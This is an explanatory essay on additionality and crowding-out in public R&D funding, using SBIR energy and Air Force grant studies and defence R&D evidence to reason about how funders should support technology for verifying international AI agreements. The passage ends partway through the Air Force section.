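# Additionality and crowding-out in public funding of AI verification technology

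## Additionality, crowding-out and the choice facing funders of AI verification

Additionality is the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. Economists use the idea mainly to judge public support for research in companies, where a government can easily pay for work the company would have funded itself. Crowding-out is a fall in private spending caused by public spending on the same thing, and crowding-in is a rise. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant, known as the counterfactual, so every estimate of additionality depends on some way of reconstructing it.

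AI verification means checking whether a party's claims about its AI training, models or computing use are true. States may want such checks before they sign an AI agreement or keep to one. Much of the technology has no customers yet, but companies already spend their own money on zero-knowledge proofs (a kind of cryptography) and confidential computing (security features in chips) for reasons unrelated to treaties. Public funders, which here include foundations, can pay for protections that no company has reason to build, for adapting tools that companies are building anyway, or for the people and institutions that would carry out inspections.

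### Why markets underfund research

Cunningham, Gök and Laredo (2012), in *The Impact of Direct Support to R&D and Innovation in Firms*, trace the standard argument for subsidising research and development (R&D) to Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962). One firm can use a piece of knowledge without reducing what is left for others, and the firm that paid for it can rarely stop them from using it too. The firm therefore bears the full cost while others receive part of the benefit, which economists call a spillover. Because the firm counts only its own share of the benefit when deciding how much to spend, it spends less than would be best for society. Patents reduce this underinvestment but don't eliminate it.

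Suppose a project costs $10 million and would bring the company $8 million and everyone else $12 million. Society would gain $10 million overall, but the company would lose $2 million, so it would need a grant of slightly more than that to go ahead. If the project would instead bring the company $13 million, the spillover would be just as large, but no grant would be needed. In *Assessing the Effect of Public Subsidies on Firm R&D Investment*, Zúñiga-Vicente, Alonso-Borrego and colleagues (2014) therefore argue that public money should go only to projects that are socially desirable and would not otherwise happen, though they concede that such projects are hard to identify. They also point to a second market failure. Lenders know less about a research project than the firm does, so a good project can fail to get finance even if the firm could keep all the profit.

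The gap between private and social returns to research is hard to measure because a company's new product may both teach other firms something and take their customers. If the second effect were larger, firms might be doing too much research rather than too little. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by measuring how close pairs of US firms were in the technologies they patented and, independently, in the markets where they sold. They used changes in federal and state tax incentives for R&D to identify cause and effect. The beneficial spillovers were clearly larger, and the social return was at least twice the private one.

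Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the exercise with data running to 2015 and nearly three times as many firms. They put the social return at 58% and the private return at 14%, a ratio of about four to one. By these estimates, an extra dollar in a firm's stock of R&D raises yearly output across the economy by 58 cents and the firm's own output by 14 cents. The original study's estimates were 55% and 21%.

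Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, the working version of the paper, give the arithmetic. The median firm had $2.345 of output for each dollar of R&D stock. Its own R&D raised its productivity with an elasticity of only 0.015, while the R&D of technological neighbours did so with an elasticity of 0.231. Hence:

- Social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%
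- Private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 13.6%

The 0.043 represents business taken from rivals, which benefits the firm but not society. On these numbers, business taken from rivals makes up about three-quarters of the private return, and spillovers make up almost all of the social return. The calculation treats all firms as alike in size, R&D and links to other firms, so it gives a rough average and is a poor guide to any single company.

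Arqué-Castells and Spulber (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D*. They observe that the usual method treats all diffusion of knowledge as leakage, although firms also license and sell technology to one another. Once they count those deals, the gap between social and private returns shrinks. The University of Groningen's summary of the paper (2022) attributes about 10% of the revenue of the listed US firms in the sample to gains from such trade. The objection is strongest where a market for the technology already works, as it does for chip security.

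Estimates of the return on public research money are high but vary widely. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), a rapid evidence review, reports a gross social return of 140% to 210% for non-defence public R&D, but notes that researchers agree on little about the size of the benefits. *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D* (Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, 2026), a US Congressional Budget Office working paper, models an extra $30 billion a year for ten years. According to Conversable Economist's *How Much Does Federal R&D Pay Off* (2026), the modelled gain over 30 years is $3.57 in GDP per federal dollar if the government borrows the money, and $3.82 if the spending does not add to the deficit. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, roughly calculate that the United States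 keeps about half of the productivity benefit of its public non-defence research, with the rest going abroad. Because others get part of the benefit, a national government has some of the same reason to underspend as a company does, but a foundation with no national loyalty would not.

We can't infer much about verification from these averages. Its knowledge spillovers may even be modest. Bloom and his co-authors found lower social returns to R&D in smaller firms because those firms work in technological niches, and devices for checking treaty compliance are a very narrow niche. The better argument for public money is that companies can't charge everyone who benefits. If verification makes an agreement possible, every country that the agreement protects gains, including those that paid nothing.

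### What a grant adds

Evaluators distinguish three kinds of additionality. Input additionality is the extra resources, usually R&D spending, that a firm commits because of the support. For example, a chip maker that receives a grant might hire two more security engineers than it otherwise would have. Output additionality is the extra results, such as products or patents, and would include a security feature that the chip maker would not have shipped without the grant. Behavioural additionality is a change in how the firm works, such as starting to open its designs to outside reviewers and continuing after the grant ends.

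Behavioural additionality, the last of these, is the hardest to define. Gök's *Evaluation of Behavioural Additionality of Innovation Policy* dates the term to 1995 and finds at least four meanings in the scholarly literature, which differ on, among other things, whether the change in behaviour has to last. The OECD's *Government R&D Funding and Company Behaviour* recommends that evaluations examine all three kinds of additionality. In practice, evaluations focus mainly on money. Cunningham and his co-authors found 43 pieces of evidence on inputs, 25 on outputs and only 9 on behaviour.

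Input additionality has the advantage that it reduces to a simple ratio:

**A = (total R&D with the grant − total R&D without it) / grant**

Suppose a company would have spent $2 million of its own money on a project, and a funder gives it $1 million.

| Company's own spending after the grant | Total R&D | A | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.0 million | $2.0 million | 0 | Full crowding-out: the grant replaced private money |
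| $1.6 million | $2.6 million | 0.6 | Partial crowding-out |
| $2.0 million | $3.0 million | 1 | Private spending did not change |
| $2.5 million | $3.5 million | 1.5 | Crowding-in |

An A of 1 means that the grant increased spending by exactly its own amount. If A is below 1, part of the grant replaced money the company would have spent anyway; if A is above 1, the company added money of its own. Zúñiga-Vicente and his co-authors reserve "additionality" for crowding-in, which excludes a grant with an A of exactly 1, even though such a grant has made a large difference and so is additional in the ordinary sense.

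Campbell and her colleagues give two estimates that can be converted into this ratio, though they do not use it themselves. They assess that a dollar of federal non-defence R&D raises other R&D spending by 25 cents, so A is 1.25. For physical infrastructure such as highways, a federal dollar adds only 85 cents in total because state and local governments cut their own spending by 15 cents, so A is 0.85. In the highway case, one public funder displaces another. Similarly, in a field as small as AI verification, a government programme might lead a foundation to move its money elsewhere.

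The ratio measures spending, not the amount of research done. If only a few dozen people can do a certain kind of work, a new grant may mostly raise their pay. Total spending then rises and A looks good, but the hours spent on the problem barely increase. A study by Austan Goolsbee (1998), which Zúñiga-Vicente and his co-authors include in their survey, found that US government R&D spending crowded out private spending in this way.

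A also depends on when one measures it. Suppose a funder spends $1 million in 2027 on a tool that a company would otherwise have built with its own $1 million in 2029. At the end of 2028, the grant has added $1 million and A is 1. At the end of 2030, it has added nothing and A is 0, since the company would have done the work by then. The grant's effect is that the tool exists two years earlier. Cunningham and his co-authors report that, in most evaluations, the projects would not have gone ahead without support, or would have been slower or less ambitious. For a funder, speeding up a project is very different from making it possible. Having a tool two years earlier is worth little if it won't be used until 2035, but a great deal if governments negotiate in 2028 and will agree only to what they can already check.

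### Two grants of equal size

Spending is only an indirect measure of what a funder wants, which is working tools. In a hypothetical example, a grant to a commercial tool with many paying customers might raise its chance of being ready for verification from 80% to 84%, while a grant of the same size to a neglected tool might raise its chance from 5% to 15%.

The expected gain from a grant is the change in probability multiplied by the value of the tool. If both tools are worth V, the first grant adds 0.04V and the second adds 0.10V. But if the commercial tool is worth three times as much as the neglected one, the first grant adds 0.04 × 3V = 0.12V, which is more than the second. The two grants add the same amount when the commercial tool is worth 2.5 times as much as the neglected one. A funder who looks only for neglected work can therefore go as wrong as one who looks only for important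 work.

When the values are equal, an evaluator who only counts finished tools would rank the two kinds of grant in the wrong order. Grants of the first kind would show a success rate of 84% and grants of the second kind 15%, even though the second kind is the better use of the money.

The 5% and 15% figures are the weak point of this comparison. A tool may have poor prospects because few people have tried to build it, and then a grant could help a lot. It may also have poor prospects because the problem is close to impossible, and then a grant will not help much. The two cases look much the same from outside. If the second grant raised the chance of success only to 10%, the break-even ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.25, and the commercial tool would need only a slight advantage in value to be the better choice.

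### AI verification and who already pays for it

Any check involves a prover, whose claims are in question, and a verifier, who checks them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete account of how this might work between states. It covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months, and gives the verifier two tasks. The verifier must confirm that the prover has accurately described its declared uses of its chips and that those uses follow the rules. It must also confirm that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres.

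They describe six layers of evidence. The first is security features inside the AI chips. Two more are external devices: taps on the network cables between chips, and sensors that record quantities such as power use. The remaining three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. A full version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance alone, and using several would provide backup if one failed. Each layer must also protect secrets, because no state will give a rival its best models to prove they are harmless.

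Zero-knowledge proofs address that last difficulty by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a model, run an agreed safety test, and then prove that the model with that fingerprint got a certain score, without showing anyone the model. The verifier could rely on the mathematics rather than the developer's word. However, the proof covers only that calculation, so it cannot show that the developer has no second model elsewhere. Blockchain companies and their investors pay for much of the engineering behind these proofs, because the same technique lets a blockchain confirm a large batch of transactions with little computation or keep the details of a payment private.

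Confidential computing does a related job with hardware. The chip isolates and encrypts data while processing them, so that even the machine's owner cannot read them. It can also issue an attestation, a signed report of the device's identity and the software it is running. Chip makers and cloud firms develop the technology because customers such as banks and hospitals want to process sensitive records on rented computers. Baker and colleagues note that some versions are already common because they improve ordinary cybersecurity.

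Researchers disagree somewhat about how far existing technology would go. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, and some with the hardware they have now. They think checks on data centres are possible within a few years, given serious effort to build and install special-purpose devices and a data centre that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research has made substantial progress. A funder who agrees with Baker and colleagues would put more into research, relative to construction and pilots, than one who agrees with Harack and colleagues.

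### Three uses of a grant

One use of public funding is to close adversarial gaps. A bank that rents a confidential-computing chip trusts the chip maker but worries about the cloud firm, and perhaps about other tenants of the same machine. A state checking a rival cannot trust the chip maker, because the rival's government may be able to order the chip maker, the cloud firm and the users to collude, and an attestation is reliable only if the key that signed it stays secret. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification. Apart from a few defence and intelligence agencies, it is hard to think of a customer who distrusts the entire supply chain. Crowding-out should therefore be slight, and the main risk, as with the 5% tool, is that the work fails.

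Commercial adaptation means changing a tool built for paying customers so that it can serve verification, for example by having a chip's existing security features keep a record of its workloads for confidential analysis. The advantage is scale, because a feature that a leading chip maker adopts ends up in data centres around the world without a treaty requiring it. The risk is that the company had already planned the feature and would have paid for it without the grant. The company's own spending is also largest in these cases, so a small change in its plans, in either direction, can outweigh the grant.

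The third use, inspection capacity, covers the trained people, legal access, test equipment and institutions needed for checks. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes and interviews as relatively simple and closest to ready, though they cannot say how well either would work against a state that picks loyal staff. Private money is scarce, since no company can sell access to a foreign government's data centres. A grant might displace later public money, because governments that reach an agreement would presumably pay for inspectors then. In that case, much of the additionality would come from having inspectors two or three years sooner.

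These uses also interact, which changes the calculation. The two-grant example valued each tool separately. Suppose instead that an agreement needs both tools, or that either one is enough, and that their chances of being ready are independent.

| | No grant | Grant to the commercial tool | Grant to the neglected tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that both are ready | 4.0% | 4.2% | 12.0% |
| Chance that at least one is ready | 81.0% | 84.8% | 83.0% |

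If states need both tools, the neglected one is the limiting factor, and money for the commercial one is almost wasted. If either tool is enough, the commercial one is the better choice for funding, even though a grant raises its chance of success by less. Both situations occur in verification. The six layers are partly substitutes, since each could work alone. The parts within a layer are complements. For example, an attestation from a chip is of little use until an inspector can enter the building, find that chip in the rack and confirm that nobody has tampered with it.

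## Energy grants and defence research: does public money displace private money?

Some of the clearest evidence on whether grants displace private money comes from the US Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, which requires 11 federal agencies to set aside part of their research budgets for firms with fewer than 500 employees. At the Department of Energy, a firm first competes for a Phase 1 award, which in 2013 paid up to $150,000 for about nine months of proof-of-concept work. Winners can then compete for a Phase 2 award of up to $1 million over two years. Firms don't have to contribute their own money, and the government takes no shares in them.

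*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studied ranked applications to the energy programme and found that a Phase 1 award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier study of SBIR found that awards displaced private research spending dollar for dollar. Both results could be right, because they concern very different companies.

### Comparing firms on either side of the line

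Simply comparing winners with losers would reveal little about a grant's effect, because officials try to pick the better firms, which would raise more money anyway. Regression discontinuity avoids this problem by comparing applicants just above and just below the award line. If a competition has two awards, the firms ranked second and third are probably much alike, but only one of them gets a grant. A large difference between winners and losers across such pairs is likely to be the effect of the money.

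The department's procedures suited this method. Each competition covered a narrow topic, such as solar-powered desalination, and on average drew about ten applicants and made 1.7 awards. Officials ranked the applicants with the help of outside reviewers and sent the list to a separate office, which decided how many to fund. The officials did not know where the cutoff would be, so they could not easily place a favourite above it. In *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, an earlier draft of the same study with fuller tables, Howell (2014) checked that firms above and below the cutoff had similar ages, patents and previous funding.

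The estimates come from an equation of this form:

**Y = α + τW + f(R) + βX + δ + ε**

Y is the outcome, such as whether the firm later raised venture capital. W is 1 for winners and 0 for losers. R is the firm's rank relative to the line between winners and losers, so the lowest-ranked winner is +1 and the highest-ranked loser is −1. The term f(R) allows for better-ranked firms doing gradually better. X covers the firm's history, δ the competition it entered, and ε everything else. τ is the effect of the grant, which appears as a jump in the outcome at the line.

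Strictly, τ applies only to firms near the funding cutoff. It is therefore useful to a funder deciding whether to support a few more applicants, but it is a weaker guide to the effect of grants to the top-ranked applicants, who might have found private money most easily.

### The small award and the large one

Winning a Phase 1 award raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. When Howell compared only the lowest-ranked winner with the highest-ranked loser in each competition, the gap was 9.8 percentage points. Other versions of the calculation gave 7 to 14 points. More than two-thirds of the effect appeared within two years. The share of firms that ever earned revenue rose from 52% to 63%, but the size of this effect is uncertain because the data don't show when the revenue began.

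Howell's *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs* (2019) added census data on revenue and jobs. Combined with the venture capital results, it gives this picture:

| Outcome | Phase 1 award | Phase 2 award |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of later venture capital | From 10% to 19% | No measurable effect |
| Patents, weighted by citations | Up about 250% | Roughly doubled |
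| Revenue | Up about 15% | No measurable effect |
| Employees | Up about 19% | No measurable effect |

The Phase 2 figures for patents and growth come from a weaker method, because few firms competed for each award. The 2019 report compares winners with losers, which should overstate the award's effect if the losers were worse firms. Even so, Phase 2 awards had less effect than Phase 1 awards, despite being worth almost seven times as much.

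Part of the reason is which firms applied. Of the Phase 1 winners, 37% never applied for Phase 2, and 19% of those firms raised venture capital within two years of their first award. Among firms that did apply, the figure was 8% for winners and 9% for losers. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of this research, attributes much of this to eligibility rules that excluded firms that were majority-owned by investors or had changed their business strategy. Phase 2 therefore went mainly to firms that investors had passed over. This is evidence against Phase 2's design, but only weak evidence against large grants in general.

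Even if a Phase 2 award raised the chance of venture capital by 12 points, the top of Howell's range, a Phase 1 award would still add five times as much per dollar. It adds 9 points for $150,000, or 60 points per million dollars. In 2012, the department spent $112 million on 111 Phase 2 awards and $38 million on 257 Phase 1 awards. Brown and Howell (2018) calculate in *The Effect of DOE SBIR Grants on Firm Outcomes* that the Phase 2 money could have paid for 750 more Phase 1 awards.

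That calculation holds only if investors have enough money for all the extra firms. If venture funds will put only a fixed amount into clean energy, a grant may help one firm raise money that another would have received. Howell looked for this by separating out competitions in which winners and losers came from the same city and so probably approached the same investors. The effect was 11.9 points in those competitions and 9.9 points in the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But the data can't show whether firms that never applied lost out, or whether total investment in clean energy rose. They also don't give the additionality ratio A from the previous section, since raising venture capital is not the same as spending more on research.

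### Why a small award helped

Howell found little sign that an award works as a seal of approval, telling investors that experts had judged the firm to be good. Apart from the jump at the award line, the experts' ranking of a firm did not predict whether it would raise money, so their opinion contained little that investors could use. Nearly all of the 30 or so investors interviewed agreed, and one of them, Matthew Nordan, said that SBIR awards had "no signal value".

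*The causal effects of R&D grants* (Santoleri et al., 2024) tests this more directly, using regression discontinuity on an EU scheme modelled on SBIR. Firms that received money invested more and were more likely to attract private finance. Applicants that received a "quality stamp" but no money did no better afterwards.

Cash could also help by letting the founders give up less of their company to investors, but then the larger award should have helped more, and it did not. Howell concludes that the award most likely helps by funding prototyping, which lets the firm show that its technology works to investors who previously could not judge it. Oscilla Power, a Seattle wave-energy company, won a Phase 1 award in May 2011 to test its generator and moorings, and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Its chief executive said the proof-of-concept work had helped.

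This argument works by ruling out other explanations, and the step that relies on Phase 2 is weak because many of the most promising firms had left by then. Brown and Howell's slides don't rule out either the prototyping explanation or the one about founders' shares. Under both explanations, the money itself seems to matter more than the endorsement.

The award helped most where private finance was hardest to get. It raised the chance of venture capital by 17 percentage points for firms up to two years old, but by only 5 points for firms at least ten years old. The effect was 18 points in immature fields such as solar and geothermal energy, against 7 in mature ones. NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups* reports no measurable effect for coal and natural gas. Each previous award cut the effect on patents by 20%. Contrary to the general pattern, the award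 did more in cities with plenty of venture capital, which Howell calls a puzzle.

A start-up that makes verification hardware would resemble the firms that gained most, since it would be young and its technology hard for outsiders to assess. But investors in a solar company can expect it to sell to a large existing market. If the only likely buyers of a verification device are governments that have not yet signed an agreement, a working prototype may impress investors and still attract no private money. The start-up would then need a government or a larger foundation to pay for the next stage.

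### The evidence for displacement

Before Howell's study, Wallsten (2000) found that SBIR awards replaced firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. The study covered firms that had applied for Phase 2 awards from several agencies between 1990 and 1992. Firms that do more research tend to win more awards, so a simple correlation would not show the awards' effect on research spending. Wallsten explains in *The R&D Boondoggle*, a magazine account of the work, that the study instead used differences in agencies' SBIR budgets. Agencies must spend their whole SBIR budget, so a firm that can apply to an agency with a big budget tends to win more awards for reasons unrelated to its own quality.

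Each award was worth about $500,000, and the firm's own R&D fell by about $530,000. A is therefore (500,000 − 530,000) / 500,000 = −0.06, slightly worse than full crowding-out. But the estimate is imprecise, because only listed companies had to publish their R&D spending, which left 81 observations. The reported statistics imply a 95% range of roughly $80,000 to $980,000 in lost private spending per award, so A could be anywhere from about 0.84 to −1. The estimate would also be biased if agency budgets were linked to firms' research other than through the awards. For example, companies that relied on the Department of Defense might have been cutting research in the early 1990s because they expected fewer military orders.

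The result is believable for the listed companies Wallsten studied, which can usually raise money for a good project. Howell's typical applicant, by contrast, was a private firm about six years old. Howell's later work supports this reading, since SBIR awards in both the energy programme and a similar US Air Force programme do seem to crowd out private investment among larger firms that win many of them.

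David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, set out a model that explains why access to money matters so much. A firm lists its possible projects in order of expected return, and works down the list until the next project would earn less than the money for it costs. The effect of a grant then depends on how that cost changes as the firm needs more money:

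| The firm's access to money | What the grant does | A |
|---|---|---|
| It can't raise any more | The whole grant becomes extra research | 1 |
| It can raise more, at a rising cost | Part of the grant replaces its own money | Between 0 and 1 |
| It can raise all it wants at a steady cost | The firm was already doing every profitable project | 0 |

In this model, A can exceed 1 only if the grant changes something else, such as the terms on which investors offer money or the returns on the firm's other projects. A successful prototype could change either. A large chip maker is closest to the bottom row. A grant to such a company can have an effect only if it pays for a project that would lose the company money.

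David and colleagues also reviewed about thirty statistical studies. More of the studies found that public and private R&D rise together than found that public money displaces private money, but they called the findings "ambivalent" overall. They warned against simply counting results, because the studies covered different countries, periods and programmes, and few had anything like a proper control group.

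Later reviews are more favourable. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026), written for the Finnish institute Labore, surveys about twenty years of research and concludes that subsidies and tax credits generally raise private R&D. Their effects on patents are less certain, and their effects on productivity are the least certain. Fornaro also summarises earlier surveys. In the one by Zúñiga-Vicente and co-authors, around 60% of studies supported crowding-in, and the rest found either crowding-out or no significant relationship. A 2015 survey by Becker found that older studies were more likely to report crowding-out.

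Publication bias makes such counts look too favourable. Researchers and journals prefer clear positive results, so a small study that finds no effect is less likely to be published. Dimos and Pugh's 2016 meta-analysis combined 52 studies of individual firms and tried to correct for this. According to Fornaro, the corrected evidence still ruled out crowding-out, but private spending responded only weakly. This suggests an A of about 1, meaning the grant adds little more than its own amount. ITIF (2020) cites a higher OECD estimate of $1.70 of research per public dollar, while the Congressional Budget Office assumes $1.25 for non-defence research.

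### Why the studies disagree

Access to finance and the way officials choose projects each explain some of the spread. Wallsten points out that SBIR's guidelines told managers to look for commercial promise, as a private investor would. In a 1992 report, Congress's auditors questioned whether the Department of Defense should put more emphasis on sales, because fewer of its SBIR projects had reached the market. A manager could satisfy such criticism by funding safer projects, including ones that firms would have paid for themselves. The energy officials Howell studied may have avoided this because they could not tell which firms would succeed. A funder of chip security would find it much easier to identify safe projects, since large companies announce their product plans.

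Subsidy intensity, the share of a project's cost that the grant covers, also affects what a study finds. If a funder pays half and requires the company to match it, every grant comes with private money, whether or not the company would have spent it anyway. SBIR pays the full cost, so any extra private money has to come later. A study that stops when the grant ends would miss it, which matters because Becker's survey found that direct subsidies have larger effects in the medium to long term.

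Most studies of private spending also ignore the cost of applying. According to Fornaro, a 2026 study by Takalo and co-authors finds that direct subsidies in Finland reduced overall welfare because of application costs, while tax credits increased it. Howell reports that an application for the energy awards can take one or two employees two months. If all ten firms in a typical competition spent that long, they would use 20 to 40 months of staff time competing for about $255,000 in Phase 1 awards. In a field with few experts, shortening the application form might add more research than slightly increasing the budget.

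### Defence research and private R&D

Studies of single firms can miss effects on competitors and suppliers. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied whole industries across OECD countries and, separately, French firms. They found that a 10% increase in government-funded R&D led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded R&D. Private R&D in the same industry also rose in other countries.

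Such comparisons can mislead because governments don't choose industries at random. If they support industries that are already growing, public money will seem to attract private money even when it has no effect. If they rescue declining ones, it will seem to drive private money away. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes government funding but should have no other link to private research. Their instrument was the change in an industry's predicted defence R&D.

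Defence budgets depend largely on wars, threats and politics, and some industries do much more military research than others. Suppose one industry normally receives 20% of a country's defence R&D and another receives 1%. If the total rises by $1 billion after a foreign crisis, we would predict $200 million more for the first industry and $10 million more for the second, without knowing how either is doing commercially. If private R&D then rises more in the industry with the larger predicted increase, the public money is a plausible cause.

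Unlike a body that only awards grants, a defence ministry that pays for research on a new radar may later buy thousands of radars, so companies have a reason to invest in order to win the orders. David and colleagues list this signal of future demand among the main ways public contracts can stimulate private spending. They also note that a contract can displace private spending by paying for research that a company would have done anyway to prepare its bid. The positive result for defence may therefore depend partly on having a customer with a large budget, which most verification technology doesn't have.

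The percentages also need care, because their value in dollars depends on how much private R&D there is to begin with. Take three hypothetical industries, each with $100 million of government-funded R&D, and apply a response of 5.5% to a $10 million increase:

| Private R&D before | Extra private R&D | A |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $55 million | 6.5 |
| $100 million | $5.5 million | 1.55 |
| $10 million | $0.55 million | 1.06 |

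The top row is unlikely to hold exactly, because the 5% to 6% is an average over very different industries. The bottom row is more relevant to protections against hostile states. Where companies spend almost nothing, even a large percentage increase in their spending adds almost no private money. That would not be a reason to avoid the grant, because it would still add its full amount to total spending.

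Moretti and colleagues also found that the extra private R&D raised productivity, though Fornaro describes the effect as relatively small. Fornaro's review also covers Fieldhouse and Mertens, who found long-run productivity gains from US non-defence R&D but no similar effect from defence R&D.

### When the money goes into wages

Some of the extra R&D spending may go into higher pay instead of more research, because salaries make up most R&D spending and new scientists take years to train. Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) used US survey data on pay and found that government R&D spending significantly raised the wages of scientific staff, especially in defence-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalist's account of the study, adds that civil, mining, industrial and chemical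 engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise.

Goolsbee estimates that, because of these wage effects, conventional figures for the effectiveness of R&D policy may be 30% to 50% too high. Applied to the defence result, this would cut the extra private R&D from 5–6% to about 3.3–4.6%. The correction is rough, since Goolsbee was not studying the same data. The effect is still positive after the correction, and the productivity gains also suggest that the money funded some real research. Fornaro cites another study, by Wolff and Reinthaler, which found that subsidies in OECD countries raised R&D spending more than research employment, as we would expect if part of the money went into pay.

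Higher wages also harm organisations that receive no grant, because they have to pay more to keep their staff. Some will do less research as a result. This widens the gap between funded and unfunded firms, so a study that compares the two groups would overstate the grant's benefit.

Pay can rise after a grant for other reasons. In Howell's 2019 figures, a Phase 1 award increased payroll by 29% and the number of employees by 19%, so about two-thirds of the extra payroll came from having more people. Howell and Brown find in *Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages?* that the pay rises went to people who already worked at the firm, especially those who had been there longest. They think these employees had accepted low pay while the firm was short of cash and were now being compensated. Such raises mean the grant buys somewhat less research time, but they don't push up pay across the field.

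AI verification is more exposed to Goolsbee's problem than most fields because so few people specialise in it. Suppose a field has 40 specialists who each cost $250,000 a year, for a total of $10 million, and funders add $2 million. The growth in the number of specialists depends on the elasticity of supply, η, which is the percentage increase in their number for each 1% increase in pay. If all the money goes on salaries, the number of specialists grows by a factor of 1.2^(η/(1+η)).

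| Elasticity of supply | Extra specialists | Increase in pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 16% |
| 1 | 3.8 | 10% |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5% |
| Unlimited | 8 | 0% |

Total spending rises by $2 million in every row, so A is always 1, but the amount of new work varies by a factor of more than five. In the top row, a foundation that already employed ten of these people would also have to spend about $390,000 more a year to keep them.

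The elasticity of labour supply is probably low for the first year or two and higher later, as students choose the subject and engineers move in from related work. That favours steady funding over a sudden surge, and it makes fellowships and training more valuable than their direct output suggests. The gain from hiring also depends on where the new people come from. Hiring a chip-security engineer from commercial work increases the effort on verification but takes some away from commercial security, while hiring one from another verification group mostly moves existing work between groups.

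### From averages to one small technology

These studies give funders a reasonable starting point. The energy results suggest that a grant is unlikely to displace private money when a young company needs a modest sum to test an unfamiliar device. Displacement is a serious risk when a large, profitable company is improving a product it already sells, so the funder should ask for evidence that the work would not happen without the grant. The studies' figures don't carry over to AI verification, because none of the studies covers a technology whose main customer might be a treaty body.

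An average can also hide large differences between grants. If 60% of grants had an A of 1.5 and 40% had an A of 0.25, the average would be 1, although no grant had that value. Similarly, although 60% of studies favour crowding-in, a particular grant does not necessarily have a 60% chance of attracting private money. The studies differ in size and quality, and many cover the same few countries.

Even where private money is available to replace public money, it may produce different results. Howell's summary describes a study of cuts in federal funding for university researchers. Private funders partly filled the gap, and a large cut doubled a researcher's chance of being an inventor on a patent. It also nearly halved their chance of founding a high-tech start-up, and they published less, especially basic research. A comparison of total spending would miss these changes and could make much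 of the federal money look unnecessary. The changes matter for verification because a state will want to examine the tools that its rivals use to prove their compliance. If private money would have produced a secret design and a grant produces a public one, the grant has made a difference even if A is 0.

Verification funders also can't repeat Howell's study on their own grants. Howell's energy estimates are based on about 5,000 applications. With only 20 winners and 20 losers, and the same increase from 10% to 19%, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way, more than twice the effect. Detecting the effect reliably would take around 240 firms in each group.

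Wallsten recommended that agencies publish their near-winners as well as their winners, so that evaluators could see whether the rejected projects found private money. A verification funder could similarly keep its ranked list and check on the highest-ranked rejected proposals after two years. If most of the rejected chip-security projects have gone ahead with company money and most of the rejected tamper-detection projects have stopped, the funder should shift money from chip security to tamper detection in the next round.

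## US Air Force grants for adapting commercial technology

The firms that won energy grants hoped to sell mainly to private customers, but the US Air Force may later buy the products of research it funds through its own part of the SBIR programme. Since 2018 it has run "Conventional" competitions, in which it specifies what it wants, alongside "Open" ones, in which firms propose military uses for commercial technology they are already developing.

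Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared Open and Conventional awards. Winning an Open award made a firm more likely to get a later defence contract, raise venture capital and obtain a patent. Winning a Conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, and mainly made the firm more likely to win further SBIR awards.

### Two competitions under the same rules

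One Conventional topic was "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". Open topics did not specify a technology. Firms instead had to show that they could develop something a part of the Air Force might want to buy. A Phase 1 Open award paid about $50,000 for three months' work and ended in a written report, while a Conventional one paid $150,000 for nine months.

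In both kinds of competition, three officials independently scored each proposal on its technology, its team and its commercial potential, and the budget determined how many proposals won. The researchers could therefore use regression discontinuity, as Howell had with the energy grants. Their main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Of these, 1,056 applied to Open competitions and 1,227 to Conventional ones. One of the four researchers worked for the Air Force, which never publishes the names or scores of losing firms.

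| Outcome by January 2023 | Average for all applicants | Effect of an Open award | Effect of a Conventional award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | +11.4 points | −8.6 points (could be chance) |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | +12 points | −0.6 points (could be chance) |
| Patent | 11.2% | +8.9 points | −8.7 points (weak evidence) |
| More than one later SBIR award | 3.1% | −0.7 points (could be chance) | +9.3 points (weak evidence) |

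The direction of the Open results is more certain than their size. For defence contracts, the reported statistics imply a 95% range of roughly 2 to 21 percentage points. If the central estimate is right, the Air Force spent about $440,000 on Phase 1 Open awards for each additional firm that won a defence contract. This figure excludes the larger Phase 2 awards that some of these firms later won.

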